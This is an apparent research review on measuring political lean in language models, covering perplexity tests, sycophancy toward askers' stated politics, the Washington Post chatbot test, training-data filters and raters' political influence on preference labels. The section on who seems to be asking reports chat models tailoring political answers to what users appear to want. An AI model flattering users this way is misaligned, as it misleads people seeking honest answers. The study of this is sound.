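A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Base models predict the next token throughout pretraining, so measuring their perplexity doesn't require them to understand a question or follow a format.

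The researchers tested five base models and their chat versions on party manifestos, national parliamentary debates and European Parliament speeches. The texts covered 37 languages. Longer texts are easier to predict because they give the model more context, so for the manifestos and national debates the researchers sampled texts of similar length from each party. They also measured the models' uncertainty per character, because models divide text into tokens differently.

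On the manifestos, they ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages, giving 4 points to the family that a model predicted best and 0 to the one it predicted worst. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Party family | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Social democratic | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Liberal | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Conservative | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 | 0.6 |

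Post-training hardly changed the ranking. In the European Parliament data, the correlation between the base and chat models' perplexities was 0.99 for Qwen and Llama and 0.97 for Gemma. Lerner and Yvon conclude that a model's unequal treatment of parties comes from pretraining.

This is good evidence about which texts a model predicts well, but that isn't the same as which positions it takes. A model could predict a nationalist speech perfectly and still argue against nationalism when someone asks. The European results also don't match audits, which find that chatbots usually support environmental protection. Llama's base model had a lower perplexity on speeches by the centre-right group (17.8) than on speeches by the Greens (21.0). Large parties may produce more text or write in a more conventional style, and some of the speeches may have been in the training data.

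The 0.99 correlation also has a simpler explanation, which is that some texts are harder than others for any model to predict. In the same data, the perplexities of the Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B base models correlate at 0.98 across the eight parliamentary groups, although different companies trained them. A base model should therefore resemble its chat version on this measure whether or not post-training changed its politics.

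Lerner and Yvon found that models tended to translate a party's speeches worse when they predicted those speeches poorly. Perplexity can therefore be used to detect unfair treatment in a base model, but not to determine whether that model would support a carbon tax.

### Who seems to be asking

The chat model's score also depends on what the model is told about the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six chat models the same questions while changing one sentence about the asker. Without that sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of 500 strongly partisan questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

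Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the difference to what the models assume about an anonymous asker. In a follow-up test, they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. When the person's identity wasn't given, the models chose the answer that Democrats prefer 75% of the time. When asked who the person probably was, they described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their replies. On this view, part of the lean found in audits is sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

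The experiment clearly shows that the asker's identity matters, but the explanation is less certain. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a request for a conservative answer. The researchers reply that the models that leaned furthest left moved furthest right ($r = 0.80$), a pattern they say an instruction to sound conservative wouldn't produce. But the initial lean and the size of the shift are both calculated from the same starting score, so they would tend to correlate anyway, and there are only six models.

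Their checks also suggest that the lean doesn't depend on the asker being an academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, claiming to be an "ordinary American" moved the answers right by 0.035 and claiming to be a student moved them left by 0.008, while claiming to be a conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. A chatbot that leans left for researchers will probably lean about as far left for most people who don't mention their politics.

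Törnberg and Schimmel didn't test base models. They think chat models may learn to adapt their answers to the asker because raters prefer agreeable answers. If so, some of the apparent shift from base to chat is a new sensitivity to the asker. Measuring how much would require testing both versions with the same set of askers.

### Ratings by users and the Washington Post test

In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 models without knowing which model had written them. The participants made 180,126 assessments across 30 political topics, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Members of both parties saw nearly all the models as slanted towards Democrats, with OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the most neutral.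 On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models' answers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

A simple score for such ratings is the share of readers who see a left-wing slant minus the share who see a right-wing one. It doesn't require a list of correct positions, and it captures tone and emphasis that a multiple-choice test misses. But the score depends on who the readers are, and they can't rate a position that doesn't appear in a base model's text. If the text is confused, they may call it neutral just because it is confused. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* adds that a chatbot's real effects depend on what people ask it, which companies rarely disclose. Even a careful choice of 30 topics is therefore a guess about what people actually ask.

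The Washington Post's 2026 test measured whether chatbots presented both sides of controversial political questions (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 7% of its answers and both sides in the other 93%.

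The Post had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level. A critic repeated the test on two of the models and then removed these restrictions step by step. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
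| Without any of the added instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last step kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. For example, it removed a question about using the military to conquer new territory, which few Republicans support. The Decoder makes the related objection that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

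The criticism of the 80% figure is convincing, because a thirty-word limit leaves little room for two sides and most people don't set one. But a chatbot can explain both sides fairly and still favour one of them. When the critic had other language models rescore the answers to the remaining questions, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29% of Claude's still favoured the left at least slightly.

OpenAI's models were the most slanted and Google's the least in both the Post's test and the survey by Westwood and colleagues, which used different methods and different generations of models. So the ranking of companies seems more reliable than any single percentage. But comparing base and chat versions requires measuring how far a model moved, and the Post's instructions alone changed GPT-5.5's result by about 46 points.

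### What a measured shift must report

A study that claims post-training moved a model's political position by a certain amount should report at least the following for both the base and the chat version:

- Answer coverage, and what the researchers did with refusals, neutral answers and text that didn't answer the question.
- How often the answer stayed the same when the options changed order, with the score before and after correcting for attenuation and an interval around each.
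- The spread of scores across several wordings, with agreement counting as left-wing in half the statements and right-wing in the other half.
- The scores when the prompt gives no information about the asker, and when it describes a conservative, a progressive and someone with no stated politics.
- Evidence that the test can detect a lean in this base model. A researcher could put a committed conservative's answers in the prompt, then a committed progressive's, and check that the score moves in the right direction each time.

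If the base model fails the last check, its position is unknown. Recording it as zero would attribute the chat model's whole score to post-training.

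## What filtering and the choice of sources change

A quality filter can change the political mix of a training set even if none of its rules mention politics. Most quality filters, including Olmo 3's, are classifiers trained on examples of good and bad text. The classifier scores each page by its resemblance to the good examples, called reference texts. Developers then either drop the pages that score below a threshold or keep pages at random, with a higher probability for higher scores.

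Take a collection with 1.77 left-leaning pages for every right-leaning one, the ratio in Dolma 3. If a new filter passes 60% of the left-leaning pages and 50% of the right-leaning ones, the ratio becomes

$$1.77\times\frac{0.60}{0.50}\approx 2.12$$

Only the ratio of the two pass rates matters, so a much harsher filter that passed 6% of one group and 5% of the other would have the same effect. Three such filters in a row would raise the ratio to about 3.1.

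A filter can pass left-leaning and right-leaning pages at different rates even if it ignores their politics. Suppose it passes 80% of pages that read like news articles and 20% of pages that read like forum comments. If two-thirds of the left-leaning pages read like articles and the rest like comments, but the right-leaning pages are split evenly, the filter passes 60% of the left-leaning pages and 50% of the right-leaning ones.

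A strict threshold makes such differences larger. Suppose the scores on each side follow a bell curve with the same spread, and left-leaning pages score a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average. A threshold at the right-leaning average passes 50% of right-leaning pages and 60% of left-leaning ones. A threshold two standard deviations higher passes 2.3% and 4.0%. That would raise the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages from 1.77 to 3.1.

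The pass rates in these examples are invented, and a real filter could just as well favour the right. Dolmino 3 was filtered more than Dolma 3 and has a slightly lower ratio, 1.66, but it also draws on different sources.

### A filter tested on school newspapers

Research on what these filters prefer began with *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), in which Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. They used Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText (an open copy of a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) as examples of good text, and random pages from Common Crawl as examples of bad text. The classifier used only single words and pairs of words, and it told the two kinds of text apart about 92% of the time.

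The Reddit users who helped choose the filter's good examples were not a cross-section of the public. In a 2016 survey, 43% of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. The examples also came from a small share of sites, as 1% of the sites in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. A group with more liberals than conservatives therefore helped choose the text the filter was trained on, though this doesn't mean that the filter rewarded liberal opinions.

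To see whose writing the filter preferred, the researchers scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. These papers are all the same kind of publication, and a school's address links each one to census data about the area. Schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. With the other factors held fixed, a school's average score rose by about one point out of 100 for any of the following:

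- a county population that was 14 percentage points more urban
- 17 percentage points more adults with college degrees
- homes worth twice as much
- four times as many students

Each effect is small, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher. When Gururangan and colleagues added the 2016 Republican vote share to their regression, a county that voted 70% Republican had a predicted score 4.6 points below one that voted 30% Republican. The effects of home values and rural location were then no longer significant. The researchers left the vote share out of their main analysis because it correlates so strongly with rural location, and because they thought wealth and geography were more likely to affect students' writing than their parents' politics were.

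That explanation of the scores seems right, but a filter that marks down rural writing for its style will still remove more text from Republican areas. That text isn't necessarily right-leaning, since most school articles are about things like sports and graduation, and the study didn't classify the articles by political slant.

The filter's scores also depended on subject and style. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election would score 35 points higher than one about food. Doubling the length added nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted five. A personal account of how a carbon tax affected a family's heating bill would therefore tend to score lower than a longer, impersonal article about the tax, whichever side each took.

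Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between this filter's scores for about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones ($p = 0.085$). An article claiming that members of the "global elite" want to "cull the masses" scored 0.98 out of 1. These results don't support defending a political tilt on the grounds that the filter removes inaccurate pages and one side publishes more of them.

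### Different reference texts, different winners

Developers have used many different reference texts, and the choice affects which parts of the web remain after filtering. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who ran each site and what it covered. They then ran another page from each site through six quality filters and four language detectors.

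In one test, researchers kept only the 10% of pages that each filter scored highest. The filter trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 32% of the pages from news and media sites and 43% of those by game developers. When they instead dropped only the lowest-scoring 10%, the same filter removed 31% of the pages by home inspectors and 26% of those by estate agents. A filter trained only on Wikipedia favoured universities and film.

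The reference text alone doesn't determine which topics a filter favours. Another filter also learned from Wikipedia, but it scored pages by their perplexity, or how hard they were to predict. The topics it favoured included law and religion, and its ranking of topics correlated only weakly (0.38) with the other Wikipedia filter's.

Lucy and colleagues didn't measure political slant, but these preferences could plausibly affect it. Ceron and colleagues' outlet counts showed that popular American news sites published more left-leaning than right-leaning articles. A filter that triples the share of news would probably add some of that imbalance to the training data, while one that favours church websites might shift the data to the right on issues such as abortion.

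### The blocklist in C4

Some filters are much cruder than a classifier. The C4 corpus, built from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, leaves out every page that contains any word on a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this rule. The blocklist cut the number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, and the number of tokens by 21%. The removed documents were longer than average, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

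The list was apparently meant to remove pornography, but only 31% of the documents it excluded were largely sexual. It also removed legal and political documents. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations or were written in African American English were especially likely to contain a listed word.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to find documents in African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect. The classifier found 447,032 in C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. By this rough estimate, the blocklist removed 37% of these documents, nearly five times the rate for documents in general.

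We can't tell whether the blocklist pushed C4 to the right, because Dodge and colleagues counted who and what the missing pages mentioned, not which policies their writers supported. The blocklist removed a lot of text by and about groups that mostly vote Democratic, but *From Data to Model in Bias* still found strong progressive leanings on LGBTQ rights in C4. The blocklist may have reduced the amount of text on the subject without changing the balance of opinion much. It could even have removed hostile pages more often than friendly ones, since hostile pages may use more slurs.

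### Filters for educational value

Many developers, including Llama 3's, now filter web pages with classifiers that rate their educational value. For FineWeb-Edu, a popular dataset filtered this way, a large language model scored sample pages from 0 to 5 according to written criteria. A much smaller model then learned to predict those scores, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much. Pages that score at least 3 are usually kept.

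A page's FineWeb-Edu score depends partly on its style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar classifiers from Nvidia showed larger increases. Between 5% and 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, rose above the threshold. Average scores increased in all 26 subject areas tested. Some subjects, such as science, already scored well above others before the rewriting.

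Part of the problem is the labels that the small classifiers imitate. Human annotators scored 100 pages using the same criteria as the large language model, and their scores were 0.77 points lower on average. The researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary pages.

This stylistic preference could produce unequal pass rates. If people on one side of the carbon tax debate mostly write explainers and people on the other mostly write angry posts, an educational filter will keep more of the explainers. The filter is strict, with an average score of 1.19 and a threshold of 3, so a small difference in average style could have a large effect. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't test whether left-leaning or right-leaning pages score higher.

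Deas and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a social effect. They classified 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb, the parent dataset, as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a drop of about 97%. The exact figure is unreliable because the classifier makes many mistakes. When native speakers checked texts from C4 that it had labeled as African American Language, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. But the researchers also tested 16 filters directly, and most were more likely to keep texts in mainstream white English than texts in the dialect.

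The filter in the school newspaper study gave lower scores to writing from Republican counties, whereas this one removed a dialect whose speakers mostly vote Democratic. Both penalise informal writing by people with less social standing, who belong to both parties' coalitions. Filtering could therefore have little net effect on the balance between left and right, even if it greatly changes whose writing gets into the training data.

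Developers may not need such strict thresholds. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that classifier filters improve models mainly by removing bad text, rather than by selecting text that resembles the reference set. It also reports that the classifiers pick up irrelevant features such as length. If the first finding is right, a lenient threshold might give developers much of the benefit while distorting the political mix less. The best threshold also depends on how much computing power they have.

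None of these studies counts left-leaning and right-leaning pages before and after a current filter is applied. The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still relies on the school newspaper and website studies for its claim that filters often exclude certain communities and topics.

The nearest substitute is to compare finished datasets. Ceron and colleagues found that differently filtered corpora lean the same way, but the two least curated, the Pile and RefinedWeb, differ from Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 in the strength of their stances on foreign policy and free-market economics. Filters could have a considerable effect even if the direction of the lean stays the same. If a corpus has 1.77 left-leaning pages for every right-leaning one, a filter would have to pass right-leaning pages 1.77 times as often as left-leaning ones to produce an even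 split, but a much weaker filter could still change the strength of the lean considerably.

### Further training on partisan text

Changing the training data affects a model's stated positions only if the model picks up the change. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this early on in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit, making six corpora of about the same size. They removed hateful posts, further pretrained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus, and tested the resulting models with the Political Compass. Because RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of continuing text, the researchers had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree".

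The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 (liberal) to +10 (conservative). Most of the other shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, compared with 0.64 for news, but news changed its economic score more (0.90, compared with 0.61 for Reddit). The kind of source therefore affected which opinions changed most, perhaps because people on Reddit argue more about social issues and newspapers report more on the economy.

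The researchers also split their corpora into text from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In most cases, models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text. Updating a crawl may therefore change a model's politics even if the developer keeps the same filters.

Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa on larger partisan corpora and for more passes, but its economic score stayed near the centre and its social score never approached the extremes. They suggest that it's hard to change a lean that a model has already acquired. If so, the early and much larger part of pretraining may matter more than their experiment could show.

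These results are good evidence that training text can shift a model's political positions, but weak evidence of how far. The models are small and old, and the Political Compass has all the problems described in the previous section. If further training made RoBERTa more or less likely to fill the blank with "agree", its score would change even if its political positions didn't. This effect can't easily explain why left-leaning and right-leaning text moved the scores in opposite directions, but it could account for part of any single shift.

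### Swapping Wikipedia for Grokipedia

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) later tested the choice of source on newer models in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI produces with its Grok model. Earlier research had found that Grokipedia's political content and cited sources are further right than Wikipedia's. The team identified 52,304 political articles that exist in both encyclopedias, then trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia versions and another, with identical settings, on the Grokipedia versions. They did the same with the larger Qwen3-32B. They trained each copy on its articles once, which came to about 165 million tokens for the smaller model and 172 million for the larger.

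The researchers then had the models debate Political Compass statements with simulated users. Every type of user argued for both sides of each statement, with reasons that suited their politics. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it gives the state too much power. After five turns, other language models judged whether the model had accepted the user's argument. The main result is the acceptance rate for left-wing users minus the rate for right-wing users, adjusted for the position they defended and how knowledgeable they seemed.

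| Version of the model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +16.2 points | +14.3 points |
| Trained on Wikipedia | +13.1 | +8.6 |
| Trained on Grokipedia | −1.2 | +0.1 |

In the smaller model, the gap was 14.4 points lower after training on Grokipedia than after Wikipedia, and in the larger model it was 8.5 points lower. Both differences are far too large to come from chance variation between questions. In both models, the gap after training on Grokipedia was indistinguishable from zero.

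The Wikipedia version is the right comparison for the Grokipedia version because extra training on Wikipedia also reduced the gap. In Qwen3-32B, Wikipedia training reduced it by 5.7 points, 40% of the reduction after training on Grokipedia. Comparing the Grokipedia version only with the original model would overstate the effect of Grokipedia's content, because part of the reduction came from further training on encyclopedia articles of any kind.

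The experiment shows that the choice of source can change how a model treats people with different politics, even when the topics stay the same. It also shows why this choice is separate from quality filtering. A classifier that favors encyclopedic style would probably score both encyclopedias highly, so a developer would have to choose between them some other way.

The result concerns receptiveness, though, not the models' own stated positions. A model could support a carbon tax as strongly as before and still become equally willing to accept left-wing and right-wing arguments about it. The gap can also shrink because a model accepts fewer arguments from everyone. That could explain part of the result for Qwen3-32B, but it can't fully explain the result for Qwen3-8B, which became relatively more receptive to right-wing users, especially the radical right.

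### From a swap to a filter

Elbouanani and colleagues replaced all of the political text in a short final stage of training. A filter makes a much smaller change to a much larger dataset. In Dolma 3, 3.84% of the sampled documents lean left and 2.17% lean right. If a filter kept 60% of the left-leaning documents, 50% of the right-leaning ones and 55% of the neutral ones, those shares would become 4.18% and 1.97%. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would rise from 1.77 to 2.12, but the overall mix would shift by only about one document in 300. Nobody has shown that a model's positions depend on the ratio rather than on the much smaller change in the dataset as a whole.

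The timing also differs. The Qwen models were trained on the encyclopedia articles last, after post-training. Filtered web text comes first, and a developer then adds midtraining, example answers and preference labels, any of which could weaken or strengthen its effect. The amounts of text are also hard to compare, because Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 36,000 times as many as Qwen3-8B was in this experiment. A small slant repeated throughout such a long run could have a larger or smaller effect than a strong slant at the end.

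Filters also change the mix of topics and styles, which the encyclopedia experiment kept as constant as possible. If a filter affects a model's politics mainly by letting in more news and fewer personal stories, an experiment with matched articles won't show that effect.

Measuring a filter's effect directly would require pretraining two models on the same crawl, with different filters but the same amount of text, and then giving both the same post-training. Developers already train small models this way to see which filter gives the best benchmark scores. They could also test these models for political stance with little extra work, although models that small might not give meaningful answers to political questions.

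## What changes when different people label the data

Developers commission preference labels from people or from another model, whereas filters work on existing text. If the human raters lean one way politically, the chatbot could end up leaning that way too. This would require raters with different politics to label the same answers differently, and the difference to remain after their labels are turned into training data.

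### From ratings to training labels

Most raters are crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online for pay, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that they typically rank four to nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so one person's taste can decide many labels.

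Raters often disagree. In Anthropic's early work they agreed 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two answers at random. Some developers deal with this by screening raters. For InstructGPT, OpenAI marked down applicants who disagreed with its researchers. Screening makes the labels more consistent, but it can exclude people whose politics differ from the researchers', even if the screening doesn't ask about politics.

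Another solution is to give each pair to several raters and keep the majority's choice. Suppose that 60% of a company's raters prefer an answer supporting a carbon tax to an equally well-written answer opposing it. If one randomly chosen rater labels each pair, the supporting answer wins 60% of the time. With a majority vote among three raters it wins 65% of the time, and among 101 raters it wins 98% of the time. A reward model that matches the labels exactly gives the two answers scores that differ by

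$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of labels favouring the supporting answer. The difference is 0.4 with single raters and 3.9 with panels of 101. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but in the second the 40% who preferred the opposing answer have almost no influence. Whether that is a fault depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters are supposed to have.

### Labels split by party

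In *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) tested whether annotators' party affiliation affects their labels. They collected 3,750 YouTube comments on American cable news videos about LGBTQ+ issues. Using the same guidelines, a Republican, a Democrat and an independent each labelled every comment as positive, negative or neutral towards the LGBTQ+ community, or as irrelevant.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

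$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The team then trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on each group's labels and ran all three copies on 150,000 new comments.

| Pair | Agreement between people | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
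| Democrats and independents | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Republicans and independents | 0.396 | 0.573 |

The raters' politics carried over to the models, which reproduced the pattern in the human labels. For instance, the model trained on Republicans' labels classified a comment defending transphobia as positive, while the other two classified it as negative.

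Party explains only part of the disagreement, though. Even Democrats and independents agreed only moderately. The study can't show how often two Democrats would have disagreed with each other, because only one Democrat labelled each comment.

Pofcher and colleagues also trained a model on majority labels. They had to leave out the 11.3% of comments on which all three raters disagreed, and those may well be the comments where politics matters most. In two-to-one votes, the Republican rater was probably outvoted most often, since the other two groups agreed with each other more. A panel with equal numbers from each group can still produce labels that favour some groups' views.

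These models classify comments and don't answer political questions, so a chatbot trained to prefer answers that Republicans like might change more or less than the classifiers did. The topic also matters. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that the effects of annotators' traits vary between datasets and tasks, and it urges caution about applying one study's findings elsewhere.

### Who rates compared with how developers use the ratings

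The largest experiment of this kind compares the effect of who rates the answers with the effect of technical decisions. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers on five qualities, for 27,375 ratings in total. All the prompts were about gender, and many of the answers were offensive because they came from a model without safety training.

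Raters gave different scores to the same answer in about 85% of cases. Conservatives rated the answers 27% higher than liberals did on emotional awareness and 27.9% higher on sensitivity, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated the answers 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. The percentages comparing groups come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale.

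The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Those trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

Conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the answers than liberals did, but models trained on conservatives' ratings showed less of it. One possible reason is that conservatives gave good marks to answers that liberals rejected, so their models learned a lower standard. Another is that GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness more as liberals do. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but in the YouTube study it matched Democrats' labels more often than Republicans'.

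Ali and colleagues also varied the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method. The other method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Each row of the table compares two options and shows how much less toxic the first made the models.

| Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
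| Five-point scale or two-point scale | 0.044 |
| Every rating or the majority's | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |
| Every rating or only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

On toxicity, all of the technical decisions mattered more than the raters' gender. The result in the last row is partly due to the amount of data, since keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of it. But the amount of data doesn't fully explain why keeping every rating worked better than majority voting. Averaging the raters' scores leaves one rating per answer, just as majority voting does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

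For emotional awareness, the raters' politics mattered about as much as the training method. The difference between liberals' and conservatives' ratings was 0.049, and the difference between DPO and GRPO was 0.055. So whether technical choices have the stronger effect depends on the quality measured.

Political positions might depend on the raters even more than toxicity does. Liberals and conservatives both want less toxic answers, so a better training method moves the model in a direction that both groups accept. But they want opposite answers on many policies, so a better method would push the model further toward the views of whichever side labeled the data. The study doesn't test this, because it didn't measure the models' political positions.

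### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. The researchers trained two copies of one model on the same 500 survey questions and candidate answers. Simulated raters, 90% of them Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other, chose the preferred answers. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ most.

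The two copies of a small Qwen model gave different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral 7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy trained by mostly Democratic raters gave more Democratic answers on average. The raters' politics can therefore change a model's stated positions even when everything else about the training data stays the same.

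The experiment deliberately exaggerates the effect. Real companies' raters are unlikely to be split 90 to 10, and the simulation also makes each party more united than it is. A simulated Democrat always prefers the available answer that is most popular among real Democrats. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support a carbon tax, and the rest oppose it. With real raters, 66.5% of the labels would favor the tax in the mostly Democratic group and 38.5% in the mostly Republican one. In the simulation, the shares would be 90% and 10%, widening the gap between the groups from 28 points to 80.

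The strength of the training also mattered. With milder training, the two copies of Qwen differed on only 3.1% of the questions, and the two copies of Mistral on 3.8%. A company with slightly unbalanced raters and mild training might see almost no effect.

Törnberg and colleagues also tried mixing the two groups' feedback, using an even smaller Qwen model. The copies differed on 31.9% of questions when they learned from separate groups, but on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. Although each version was run only once, a drop this large suggests that random variation in training explains little of the difference between the copies, at least for this model.

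### Effects on unrelated topics

Raters' politics can affect a model's answers on political topics the raters didn't cover, but not reliably. If they affected only the topics rated, a company could limit the problem by leaving politics out of its preference data. Törnberg and colleagues tested for this spread by removing one area at a time, such as economic policy, from the preference data and then asking about that area. The two Qwen copies still differed on about a third or more of the questions, and their answers still followed party lines. The Mistral copies' answers followed party lines consistently only on economic and welfare questions, and the direction of the difference between the GPT-OSS copies varied with the topic and the prompt's wording.

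Raters' influence on a model may not spread from everyday conversation to politics at all. Researchers trained separate copies of a small Qwen model for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, each on about 600 preference pairs from raters in that country. All the pairs came from conversations without a political theme. The researchers then compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with the opinions of people in each country. No copy matched opinion in its raters' country reliably better than opinion in the other three. The American and British copies did pick up slight differences in style, such as how often they used colons.

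This is only weak evidence that national traits don't carry over. The model and the datasets were small, and all four copies were closest to American and British opinion, perhaps because the base model already was. The effect may appear with more data or a stronger signal.

Training a model on non-political preferences can also change its political answers in unexpected ways. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but usually in similar ways and without a clear lean. So if a chatbot's politics change after training on non-political labels, we can't assume it has adopted the labelers' politics.

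### Ratings without a settled preference

These experiments treat a label as a record of what someone prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that many raters have no settled preference to record. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

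The researchers looked for the same pattern in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues call the second case a constructed preference, one that the rater forms on the spot. The rater may have seen the answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

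Researchers sorted 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical text differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes, 32% to constructed preferences and 9% to mistakes such as careless reading. Only one case looked like a real preference that hadn't fully formed. The researchers chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the percentages don't describe ratings in general.

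Inconsistent raters can change the final labels. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgment on 18.6% of prompts. Their errors mostly made prompts look less harmful, so they didn't cancel out as random errors tend to.

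The new judgments may not be better. Someone who gives every alarming prompt a score of 100 will look perfectly consistent, so a consistency test may favour severe raters over careful ones. The researchers also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

Still, the objection matters for political labels, because a question like "is this answer about the carbon tax balanced?" has several reasonable interpretations. If half the raters have a real preference and split 70–30, while the other half choose at random, the overall split becomes 60–40. A study could then underestimate how much the raters' politics matter. But a company that screens out inconsistent raters probably won't remove raters from one party in particular, since ideology and other personal traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

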